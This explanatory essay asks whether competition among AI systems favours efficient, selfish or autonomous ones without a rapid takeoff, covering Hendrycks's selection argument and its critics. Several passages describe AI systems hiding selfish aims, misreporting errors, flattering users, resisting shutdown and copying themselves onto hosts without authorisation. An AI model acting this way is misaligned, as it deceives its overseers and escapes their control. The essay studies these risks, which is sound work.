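# Does efficiency win when AI systems compete and there is no rapid takeoff?

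## What efficiency, selection and takeoff mean here

Many companies sell AI systems or use them to run part of their business, and these companies compete for customers, capital and computing power. A long-standing worry is that cheaper and more productive systems will push out the rest, along with anything the rest did that cost money and earned none, such as careful safety testing. In ordinary experience, though, worse products and badly run firms can survive for years. How far each view is right depends on what counts as efficient, what exactly is competing, and how long the competition lasts.

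Suppose two AI services mark up commercial leases for law firms and list the risky clauses. One charges a dollar a lease and the other ten cents. For the cheaper service to take the market, its reviews must be about as good as its rival's, and law firms must be able to see that they are. Switching must cost less than it saves. The cheaper service must have enough computing power to serve the new customers. The rival must be unable to copy the method or cut its own price before its customers leave. And no event outside the market, such as a new law or a technical leap elsewhere, must decide the outcome first. Only the price and quality of the reviews concern efficiency, while the other conditions concern how fast the service spreads and how much time it has.

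### Efficiency

Efficiency means useful output of a stated quality per unit of resource spent, whether the resource is money, computing power or time. Putting a number on it takes some care, because a language model gets the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, adapted the economist Michael Farrell's 1957 account of productive efficiency, in which an efficient producer wastes no input and buys the cheapest mix of inputs at the going prices. Their measure is the expected cost of one correct answer:

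$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

Here C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. A model needs on average 1/R independent attempts to produce one correct answer, so C is divided by R. If a model never succeeds, its cost per correct answer is infinite, however little each attempt costs.

Suppose the dollar service gets a lease right 95 percent of the time, so a correct review costs about $1.05. If the ten-cent service is right 50 percent of the time, a correct review costs 20 cents. The ten-cent service remains cheaper until its success rate falls below a tenth of the dollar service's. At 5 percent, for example, a correct review costs $2. But the basic formula leaves out the cost of finding out which reviews are correct. If a lawyer has to spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the dollar service becomes cheaper, at about $22 per correct review compared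 with $40.20 for the ten-cent service.

A system's efficiency also depends on the task. Erol and colleagues estimated the cost of solving a problem for someone who has one model and can fall back on a human expert. For problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the estimate was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, and $2.85 with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The o1 figure was lower even though o1 costs far more per token (the unit of text, roughly a word or part of a word, by which suppliers price language models). On two-digit addition, o1 cost about 350 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

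A system can beat its rivals by arriving sooner as well as by being more efficient. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, called a system performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that it arrives sooner, or at least not much later. Efficiency in the sense above combines performance and cost but leaves out dates. He gives the example of a world where AI, past some level of capability, improves so explosively that the first project to reach that level can dictate terms to everyone else. A rival project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses even though its system is, on the crudest reckoning, four times as efficient.

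The kind of competitiveness that matters most depends on the contest. In Kokotajlo's Gradual Economic Takeover scenario, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, while no single party holds most of the power. Cost and performance decide nearly everything in that scenario, and the date hardly matters. He also sketched a decade of mostly cold conflict between powerful factions, in which clever strategy beats wealth and the quality of a faction's AI advisers matters much more than their price. He meant both scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

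A price lead can also be expressed as a lead in time. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest available cost of a correct answer to a complex quantitative problem roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. A tenfold price lead is a little over three halvings. If the cost of lease review followed a similar trend, the service that charges a dollar could reach today's ten-cent price in about a year just by keeping pace with that trend.

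### Fitness, selection and displacement

A system's efficiency does not determine how widely it spreads. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biological term "fitness" for how much an AI system propagates. More precisely, fitness is the rate at which people, firms or other AI systems copy, fund or deploy a system, relative to its rivals.

Efficiency usually helps, and Hendrycks lists it with accuracy among the traits that make an AI system more likely to be adopted. But he also lists traits that don't make a system more productive. One is merely appearing useful. A model that developers train on human approval, for example, may tell its users what they already believe. Another is being hard to remove. Operators will more often keep a system if removing it would disrupt daily operations than if it is simple to switch off. Consumer products can also spread for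 reasons other than productivity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this kind of outcome "survival of the most addictive", as when companies copied TikTok's addictive short clips because they held people's attention.

Fitness can also differ from efficiency for more ordinary reasons. The dollar lease service may have better salespeople, two years left on its contracts, or a button inside the word processor that every law firm already uses. Formal models of markets allow for this. In *Evolutionary Model of the Growth and Size of Firms* (2012), a product's sales rise when its fitness is above the market average, and both buyers and sellers contribute to that fitness. In *Dynamic Influence on Replicator Evolution for the Propagation of Competing Technologies* (2019), users choose between technologies based on their relative value to them, while companies spend money to increase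 adoption. The paper examines what lets a small newcomer overtake an entrenched leader, as Android phones overtook the iPhone.

Selection is change in a population's make-up because some variants spread faster or survive longer than others. The usual mathematical treatment, replicator dynamics, needs one line:

$$\dot{x} = x\,(f - \bar{f})$$

A variant's share x of the population grows when its fitness f is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. This can happen without anyone optimising anything. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the equation to two kinds of trading behaviour, where the better-performing kind spreads because traders imitate it and capital flows towards it. The paper distinguishes this from reinforcement learning, in which a single agent updates its own behaviour. The same distinction applies to the AI industry.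 A developer is learning when it retrains its model to run at half the cost, and selection occurs if three rivals then copy the method and a fourth closes down.

Displacement occurs when one type's share (of users, revenue or computing power) falls as another type's share rises. Its pace depends on the growth advantage, the difference between the two competitors' growth rates. A type can lose share while still growing in absolute terms. The 2012 model of firms gets its replicator equation by assuming that total sales are constant, so one product's gain has to be another's loss, but AI markets have been growing. If a market triples while a firm's share drops from 60 to 30 percent, the firm's sales rise by 50 percent.

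### Systems, firms and values

People who disagree about whether efficiency wins may have different competitors in mind. Some may mean AI models and the versions and copies that descend from them. Others may mean the firms that build or use AI systems, or the values that direct those systems, meaning the goals the systems pursue and the limits they observe in doing so.

Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows that a product can fail while its maker survives. Internet Explorer became slow and insecure, people left it for Google's Chrome and other browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Selection among browser designs was severe, but Microsoft came through it by adopting the design that had beaten its own. Its new browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. A model can also outlast the company that made it. If a company with an excellent model goes under because of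 its debts, a buyer can keep the model running.

It is harder to say which values belong to a competitor. In Gradual Economic Takeover, Kokotajlo reasons that the values that shape the future will be those of the bulk of the economy, and that these will be the values of the most successful AI designs. This assumes that systems with the same design share the same values, and they may not. In a scenario from Hendrycks, companies give their AI agents bespoke goals and constraints. One company tells its agent "don't break the law", and a less scrupulous one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". Both agents could be running the same model, so even if that model took over the whole market, either instruction could prevail.

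*Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies selection on values directly. It models a population of farmers who differ in their social preferences, roughly how they weigh other people's interests against their own. Vacant farms go to the existing types in proportion to how much each invests in expansion. A type's fitness therefore depends on how well it trades with the others it meets and how much of the proceeds it invests in expansion. Two types that trade equally well will still grow at different rates if one spends more of its gains on other things. So even if we found that efficient AI designs always displace inefficient ones, we would not know what happens to the firms, and we would know even less about what happens to the values.

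### Takeoff

The time available for any of this depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from having a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

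Those bands don't define precisely when a takeoff starts or finishes. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses only world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades. Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by another that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. The older one coincides with the beginnings of farming and rests on sparse records. A fast takeoff by Christiano's test would be the first such case in about 5,000 years.

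*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test, which is that output can respond late even when the technology advances smoothly. In a made-up example, an AI sector begins at 1 percent of world output and quadruples every year while everything else stays constant. After about 2.8 years, the world economy is only 50 percent larger than at the start, but it doubles over the next year. Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout. A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, avoids this problem by measuring capability instead of output. It defines takeoff speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

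Selection, though, depends most on whether a leader can get out of reach before its rivals respond, and neither measure captures that directly. A rapid takeoff here means a rise in capability so fast that one project could pass all the others before they respond. That project would then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to end the contest on its own terms. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another guide in the same series, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce such a lead, but wrote that without them he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

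The condition "absent rapid takeoff" matters because selection needs a population of variants and repeated rounds of copying and replacement. A project that wins outright in the first round leaves neither. Hendrycks imagines a lab called OpenMind that finds a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop an alternative. Most or all such AI agents then reflect the intentions of one group of researchers. In the story those researchers are trustworthy, but competition did not make them so. Kokotajlo describes the opposite case, where there is enough time for many designs to appear and for minor differences in cost and performance to outweigh differences in luck.

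The absence of a rapid takeoff is an assumption here, not a forecast. Even Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Change can still be fast without a rapid takeoff. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and AI generations can be very short. Buyers may respond more slowly. The ten-cent lease service could go through several versions before the first of its rival's two-year contracts comes up for renewal.

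## The argument that selection acts on AI systems, and its critics

Hendrycks gives the best-known argument that competition among AI systems could end badly for people even if nobody intends it. His argument has three main steps:

1. AI systems vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, so natural selection applies to them.
2. Firms and governments that hand more work to AI systems, and check it less, outcompete those that hold back.
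3. The systems that spread furthest will therefore be efficient, autonomous and selfish.

Anyone can check the first step against today's AI industry. The second is a testable forecast about firms. The third is mostly an inference from biology and has drawn most of the criticism.

### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions that are jointly sufficient for natural selection, none of which requires genes or even life. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), later individuals must tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from (retention, or heredity), and some variants must propagate faster than others (differential fitness).

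AI systems meet all three conditions today. They vary because developers sell many different models, and armies, companies and private users adapt them to different ends. Hendrycks expects this variety to last because he thinks capability will build up across many systems rather than arrive almost overnight in one, so his argument already assumes no rapid takeoff. Traits are retained because developers build new models from old ones, or at least reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked. A rival that imitates a successful system also preserves some of its traits, so retention doesn't require literal copying. Models also differ in fitness, since some gain more users than others.

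Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The equation also shows how little the three conditions settle by themselves:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z measures the trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, Δz is the difference between an original and its copies, and bars mark averages. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes made in copying, including changes that designers make on purpose.

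Suppose half of all AI agents ask a person before they spend money, and firms make one copy of each agent that asks and three of each agent that doesn't. Selection alone would cut the share that asks from 50 percent to 25 percent. But if developers edit a third of the copies that don't ask so that they do, the share returns to 50 percent. Lewontin's conditions hold throughout, but the trait that selection works against ends up as common as it was at the start.

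In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the most detailed reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related point. They accept that AI systems meet the conditions for selection but call those conditions minimal. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In typical biological evolution, traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small steps. AI developers constantly take ideas from each other, especially where models are open, and sometimes replace a design wholesale. The more they do this, the more the lines of descent mix and the less competition between lineages explains.

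Borrowing helps an efficient method spread quickly, but it also makes it harder for the inventor to displace rivals, who soon have the method too.

### Handing over the work

Hendrycks supports his second step with a scenario. At first, people check what their AI systems produce. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies drop the checks to save money. A company whose AI has written good targeted advertisements for a year stops supplying detailed briefs and asks for another campaign like the successful ones. To do such open-ended jobs, the AI needs access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to make these changes lose to their competitors.

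He adds that microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. At the low end, each second that a system waits for a person is equivalent to 11 days of its own time. Chip speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI system thinks, but a company still slows its systems down when it makes them wait for human approval.

None of this is data, and whether a firm gains by dropping its checks depends on what errors cost. The lease-review services described earlier allow a rough calculation. A lawyer's check costs $20 a lease. If the check catches every error and a service gets 95 percent of leases right, a law firm that skips the check saves $20 a lease but lets through an error in one lease out of 20. Skipping the check saves money overall only if an error costs the firm less than about $400. At 99 percent accuracy the threshold is about $2,000, and at 99.9 percent it is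 about $20,000.

So the pressure to stop checking grows as the systems improve, much as Hendrycks expects. But it also depends on who pays for mistakes. A law firm that must compensate its clients will keep checking for longer than one whose clients bear the loss. Liability law could therefore slow the second step a good deal without a ban.

Hendrycks argues from the history of AI that developers gave up some control at each stage of its development for the sake of performance. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing millions of games, and it was more versatile but much harder to understand. Large language models then picked up abilities that their makers had not planned or foreseen. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

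The history is accurate but incomplete, because no developer was trying to make its systems opaque. Opacity came with a method that worked better. Selection for one trait can shift another when the two are correlated. For example, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged AI agents for every token and ended up with agents that were cheap to run and mostly wrong.

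### What "selfish" means

Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. Natural selection would soon remove a gene that made lions kind to all cubs, since its carriers would leave fewer offspring. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of an organism's or a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Lions and AI systems can be selfish in this sense without intending to be.

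This definition is broad. In many cases, Hendrycks counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI system automates a task and leaves a person without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* even counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent AI, if the new systems are harder for people to interpret. The third step therefore nearly follows from the second, because under this definition any efficient system that takes over human work is to some degree selfish.

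He needs further premises to conclude that the winning systems will deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. One is that weaker constraints give an agent more options. An agent that will break the law when the expected fine is smaller than the profit can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and sometimes has a more profitable illegal option as well. Another premise is that the usual sources of altruism in nature won't protect people. Animals help their relatives and others that can return the favour, but people are not related to AI systems and may eventually have little to offer them.

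Boudry and Friederich use "selfish" more narrowly than Hendrycks does. For them, an AI system is selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. An obedient bookkeeping program that puts a clerk out of work can be selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by theirs. The disagreement is therefore partly about the definition and partly about the factual question of whether competition will favour systems that work against the people who run them.

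### Breeders and buyers

Boudry and Friederich think it probably won't, mainly because of domestication. Dogs vary, they inherit traits, and some leave more offspring than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do. But most breeds are meek and obedient, because for many generations people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats pass only in part, since most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far passed easily. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations.

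As Boudry and Friederich say, whether breeding counts as natural selection is only a question of wording. Hendrycks sets the distinction between the two aside in an appendix because it makes little difference to Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich agree on that point, but they object that he uses the broad sense of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold only for the narrow, unguided kind.

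*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), an essay for general readers with the same title as the paper, gives examples of how developers breed AI systems today. When a chatbot encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave his wife, its developer rushes to train the behaviour out. Some models have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring. Boudry thinks even national rivalry would not favour selfish systems, because a government may want killer robots but not ones that turn on it.

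The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point soon after Hendrycks's paper came out in 2023. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he noted that people already choose the AI systems that please them, such as GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want a ruthless agent, but Cowen does not look for ruthlessness when he hires research assistants, and he doubts that most employers do. He thinks a main question for the argument is how much ruthlessness people will want in the agents that act for them.

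Cowen also suggested that people could use the contracts studied in principal-agent economics to manage AI agents. An owner who cannot watch a manager constantly can pay by results. If the manager doesn't mind risk, the owner can in theory get the best possible outcome, for instance by taking a fixed fee and leaving the manager all the remaining profit. A manager who dislikes risk will want some insurance against bad luck and will therefore slack a little. AI agents that slacked altogether would lose their funding, which is itself a form of selection. The proposal requires that the AI want what the contract offers and that someone can enforce the terms. Cowen claims only that it would work for a while.

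His larger complaint was that Hendrycks had no model, though evolutionary biology and economics have many. He wanted a model that included both of his points before anyone announced a probability of doom above 80 percent, the figure he attributes to Hendrycks. Lo and Zhao have since supplied mathematics of the kind he asked for.

The comparison with breeding has a weakness, which appears in a passage from Darwin that Boudry and Friederich themselves quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders could get rid of dogs that bite because a bite is easy to notice, but an AI agent that misreports its mistakes may look better to its owner than an honest one. Hendrycks's point about systems that merely appear useful, mentioned in the previous section, applies here.

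Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfish aims in order to survive selection. They answer that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument risks assuming what it sets out to prove. For the process to count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. This is a fair reply to the case of the scheming AI, but it is less convincing about flattery or concealed errors, because buyers can favour those traits from the start without any system having selfish aims.

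### Markets that made products safer

Competitive industries have sometimes produced safer products, and Boudry and Friederich discuss two such industries. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators require it, and an airline that neglects it can go bankrupt. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.

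The two cases support different conclusions. Aviation shows that buyers can select for safety when failures are conspicuous and the buyers themselves are on board. Boudry attributes much of nuclear power's safety to public fear and to regulation so strict that reactors became slow and expensive to build. That is evidence that governments can override competition, but not that competition favours safety when nobody intervenes.

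Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why AI may be harder to handle than a nuclear reactor. Engineers can study specific ways a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could do harm in ways nobody has listed. AI developers also don't fully understand how their systems work. To this second point, Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing anything about DNA, though breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. They think such ignorance makes accidents more likely but doesn't turn guided selection into the blind kind that favours selfishness. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army that selects weapons for lethality is breeding them, just as people bred dogs to fight.

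### From single systems to whole economies

Even if each AI system does what its owner asks, people might still lose control of the economy as a whole. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* expects continued automation to produce an ecosystem of competing AI systems that people may find hard to control in the long run. Two other works describe how this could happen.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a scenario he calls a "production web", in which companies automate their management and those that automate most fully outgrow the rest. They trade more and more with one another, too fast for people to follow. Profits look excellent, so boards and regulators have trouble saying what, if anything, is wrong. Together the companies keep expanding production until they have used up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking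 water and breathable air. No single company is responsible, and if one stops, others take its place.

The early part of the story applies Hendrycks's second step to entire companies. The new claim is that companies can keep growing with hardly any human customers. That can happen if they sell to each other and reinvest what they earn, but they still have owners, who could in principle tell them to stop. Critch's story therefore works only if the owners misunderstand what is happening or are unable to act together. Faithful AI advisers would help with the first problem, since an owner could ask whether her company was ruining the water supply. They would help less with the second, because an owner who knows the answer may still carry on if stopping would only hand her market to a competitor.

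*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the argument about institutions in general. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and this dependence is part of the reason they serve people. Once AI can do the work, institutions depend on people less and have less incentive to serve them. The effects can also reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers. All of this can happen without an AI system seizing power or a sudden jump in capability.

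In Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding, many of the breeders are consumers, who select by spending money. If most people's wages fell far enough, their preferences would count for less in the market, however strongly they wanted safe and honest AI. The remaining customers would be the owners of capital and other automated companies.

But money is not people's only source of influence. Democratic governments still court the votes of pensioners, who sell no labour. The main question is whether such political power would outlast governments' economic dependence on their citizens, which helped to create it. Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil need their taxpayers less, and many of them give citizens little say, although political scientists dispute how far oil is the cause. Oil states also still need people to run them, whereas a fully automated state might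 not. Nobody has observed the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so for now their claim rests on argument and loose analogies.

### The 2026 debate over AI evolution

All of these critics accept that the comparison with dogs would fail if AI systems began to reproduce without human permission, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They write that blind selection could take over if AI systems copied themselves and competed for money and computing time, and they agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous. In 2026 the dispute turned to how close AI systems are to this.

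The argument began with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution. The paper distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control.

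Some researchers think AI could evolve faster than any organism. According to an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could inherit traits that their predecessors acquired, and could improve by design without waiting for chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them, and compares this to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. According to the announcement, the researchers want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

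Boudry answered in a letter to the journal and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He welcomed the paper, which draws a distinction similar to his own between domestication and blind evolution, and he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. He disagreed with the authors only about how near that threat is. By then the two sides hardly disagreed about definitions.

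Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make three factual points in *Reply to Boudry*. First, breeding itself can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and will miss rare but catastrophic failures. Second, a system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire new abilities, including the ability to replicate. Third, on timing, they cite one preprint in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

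These results are relevant but limited, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying is not yet a product of evolution. To sustain a population, the copies would also have to pay for or steal computing power, avoid removal, and pass on differences that affect how well later copies do. Whether a system can do each of these is an empirical question, and it might manage one long before the others.

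The rest of the reply is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. One can accept this principle and still think Boudry is right about the timing. Müller and colleagues also say that their intuitions agree with Hendrycks's, which is weak evidence about timing.

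In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026), Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject a premise that Hendrycks shares with his critics, that evolutionary AI would be dangerous because it would be selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI could evolve in uncontrolled ways. If Ramsey and Tao are right, evolutionary AI would still be dangerous even if Boudry and Friederich are right about selfishness. The two critics partly concede this when they say that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

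Boudry and Friederich also doubt that blind evolution would last, even if people lost control. They suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own development because they would have no reason to leave it to trial and error. That may be true of each system or group of systems. But if several groups compete for the same computing power, some will still grow faster than others, however carefully each one plans. Selection between groups would therefore continue, just as well-managed firms still compete with each other.

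Some of this can be measured. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask of any AI system whether it can "become a lineage". They would test for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or rewriting its own instructions.
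- Some pressure favours certain variants, such as market performance or success at evading removal.
- The system has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

An ordinary commercial agent could already have the last four of these properties. Its developer carries its prompts over from version to version and rewrites them, customers favour some versions over others, and it uses a browser to do its job. The first property, making its own copies, separates the breeder's world from the feral one. As long as people make the copies, a system spreads by being, or seeming, worth paying for. A system that made its own copies would spread by getting computing power and would not have to be useful to anyone.

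## Whether agents with costly values lose to agents without them

The dispute about feral AI grows out of an older worry that competition eliminates whatever does not help a competitor compete. Bostrom set it out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Some agents, which he called eudaimonic (from the Greek word for flourishing), spend part of what they own on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play. Others spend everything on growing and reproducing. These agents expand faster, so they end up with almost everything unless something holds them back.

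Bostrom described two ways this could happen once minds run on computers, though he claimed only that they were possible. In one, people who have copied their minds into software hand over one mental task after another to specialised modules that do them better, until the economy contains a great deal of intelligence but nobody who is conscious. In the other, the minds that survive never stop working. Human art and humour may have lasted because they show mates and allies how healthy and clever someone is, and agents with a more efficient way to prove their quality could drop them.

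A similar process took place in a test tube in the 1960s, when the biologist Sol Spiegelman supplied the RNA of a virus with everything it needed for copying. The strands no longer had to infect anything, so shorter ones that copied faster took over, and after 74 rounds the survivors had lost most of the original sequence. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) uses this shortened RNA, known as "Spiegelman's monster", as an image of what technology may do to people. As technology loosens the limits on bodies and minds, people can shed the traits those limits made necessary, and anyone who keeps those traits may be outcompeted.

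The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He describes colonists racing outward with nobody in charge. Those who use new star systems only to launch more ships get ahead of those who also use them for other things. After enough rounds, the colonists at the frontier are the ones who use up whatever they find to launch more ships.

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the best-known essay on the subject, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, collects cases in which competitors sacrifice something they care about to keep competing. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter for one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then stops paying for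 his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Whatever the others do, each farmer earns $299 more by polluting, so they all end up polluting and earning nothing.

In one historical example, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, and the larger population usually won the fight for land. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this kind of outcome evolutionary, meaning that competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

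Many inefficient practices survive today, however, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels despite nuclear's safety record. Assadi gives two reasons why this is not very reassuring. Most societies now live far above subsistence and can tolerate some waste, but that may not last if incomes stop growing and population catches up. Technology has also been changing too quickly for selection to fully act on any one set of institutions.

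### Saving now and spending later

The main reply is that an agent can delay spending resources on what it values. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too can expand at close to the maximum speed and build their happy societies once they hold the territory.

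Christiano (2019) extended this reasoning to competition between people and AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with people's, and flexible influence is influence that people can decide later how to use.

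The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

To apply the argument to AI, suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. People divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group copies the AI's strategy. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the AI on average, so people should end up with 99 percent of the influence. This conclusion depends on the symmetry, so it fails if the AI can do something that the groups cannot or will not copy.

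Suppose two automated firms, A and B, each start with $100 million, earn 10 percent a year and reinvest all of it. A's owner wants to endow hospitals, while B's owner wants B to be as large as possible. After 50 years each firm has about $11.7 billion, so A's charitable aims have not slowed its growth.

Now suppose that A has to spend 5 percent of its capital on hospitals at the end of every year, because patients can't wait 50 years. A's capital grows by only 4.5 percent a year. After 50 years it has about $900 million, and its share of the two firms' combined wealth has dropped from 50 percent to 7 percent. After 100 years the share is 0.6 percent. If A consumes a fraction c of its capital each year, the ratio of its wealth to B's after n years is

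$$\frac{A_n}{B_n} = (1-c)^n$$

The rate of return cancels out, so A does not catch up if both firms become more profitable.

But the result depends on how the cost arises. If A spends 5 percent of its yearly income, rather than of its capital, it still has 44 percent of the combined wealth after 50 years. If it spends 5 percent of its capital only once, its share falls to 48.7 percent and stays there. In this model, a costly value is ruinous only when the cost recurs and grows with the agent.

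Even in the bad case, A ends up nine times richer than it began. An owner who cares about the number of hospitals may be content with that. A's shrinking share matters more if B can use its wealth against A, by outbidding it for land and electricity or by force.

Christiano relied on the difference between one-off and repeated losses when he considered people who care mainly about the near future. He argued that they will spend what they have and drop out of the contest, which gives unaligned AI a single advantage, and that people who care about the long run can then keep pace. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, called this too glib, because a single loss could be very large if most people are short-sighted now but would, on reflection, have wanted to save. Christiano agreed that people might waste their opportunities, for example by giving their resources to an unaligned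 AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai also objected that an AI that defers to its user will inherit the user's mistakes, while a rival AI plans without them. Christiano replied that the user need not dictate the plan. She can ask the AI to make money and keep her in control of it, and let the AI work out which resources are worth having. This answers the objection only if people can build an AI that is as shrewd as its rivals and still faithful to its user, which is a large part of what the assumption was supposed to allow.

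Saving also has to end at some point. If A must match B's investment for ever, it never builds a hospital and behaves just like B. Assadi suggests that A could safely start to spend if defence becomes much easier than attack. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life without having to match the farmers on the mainland. Distance might give similar protection in space, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. It is an open question whether anyone would save for that long.

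### Races that nobody wants

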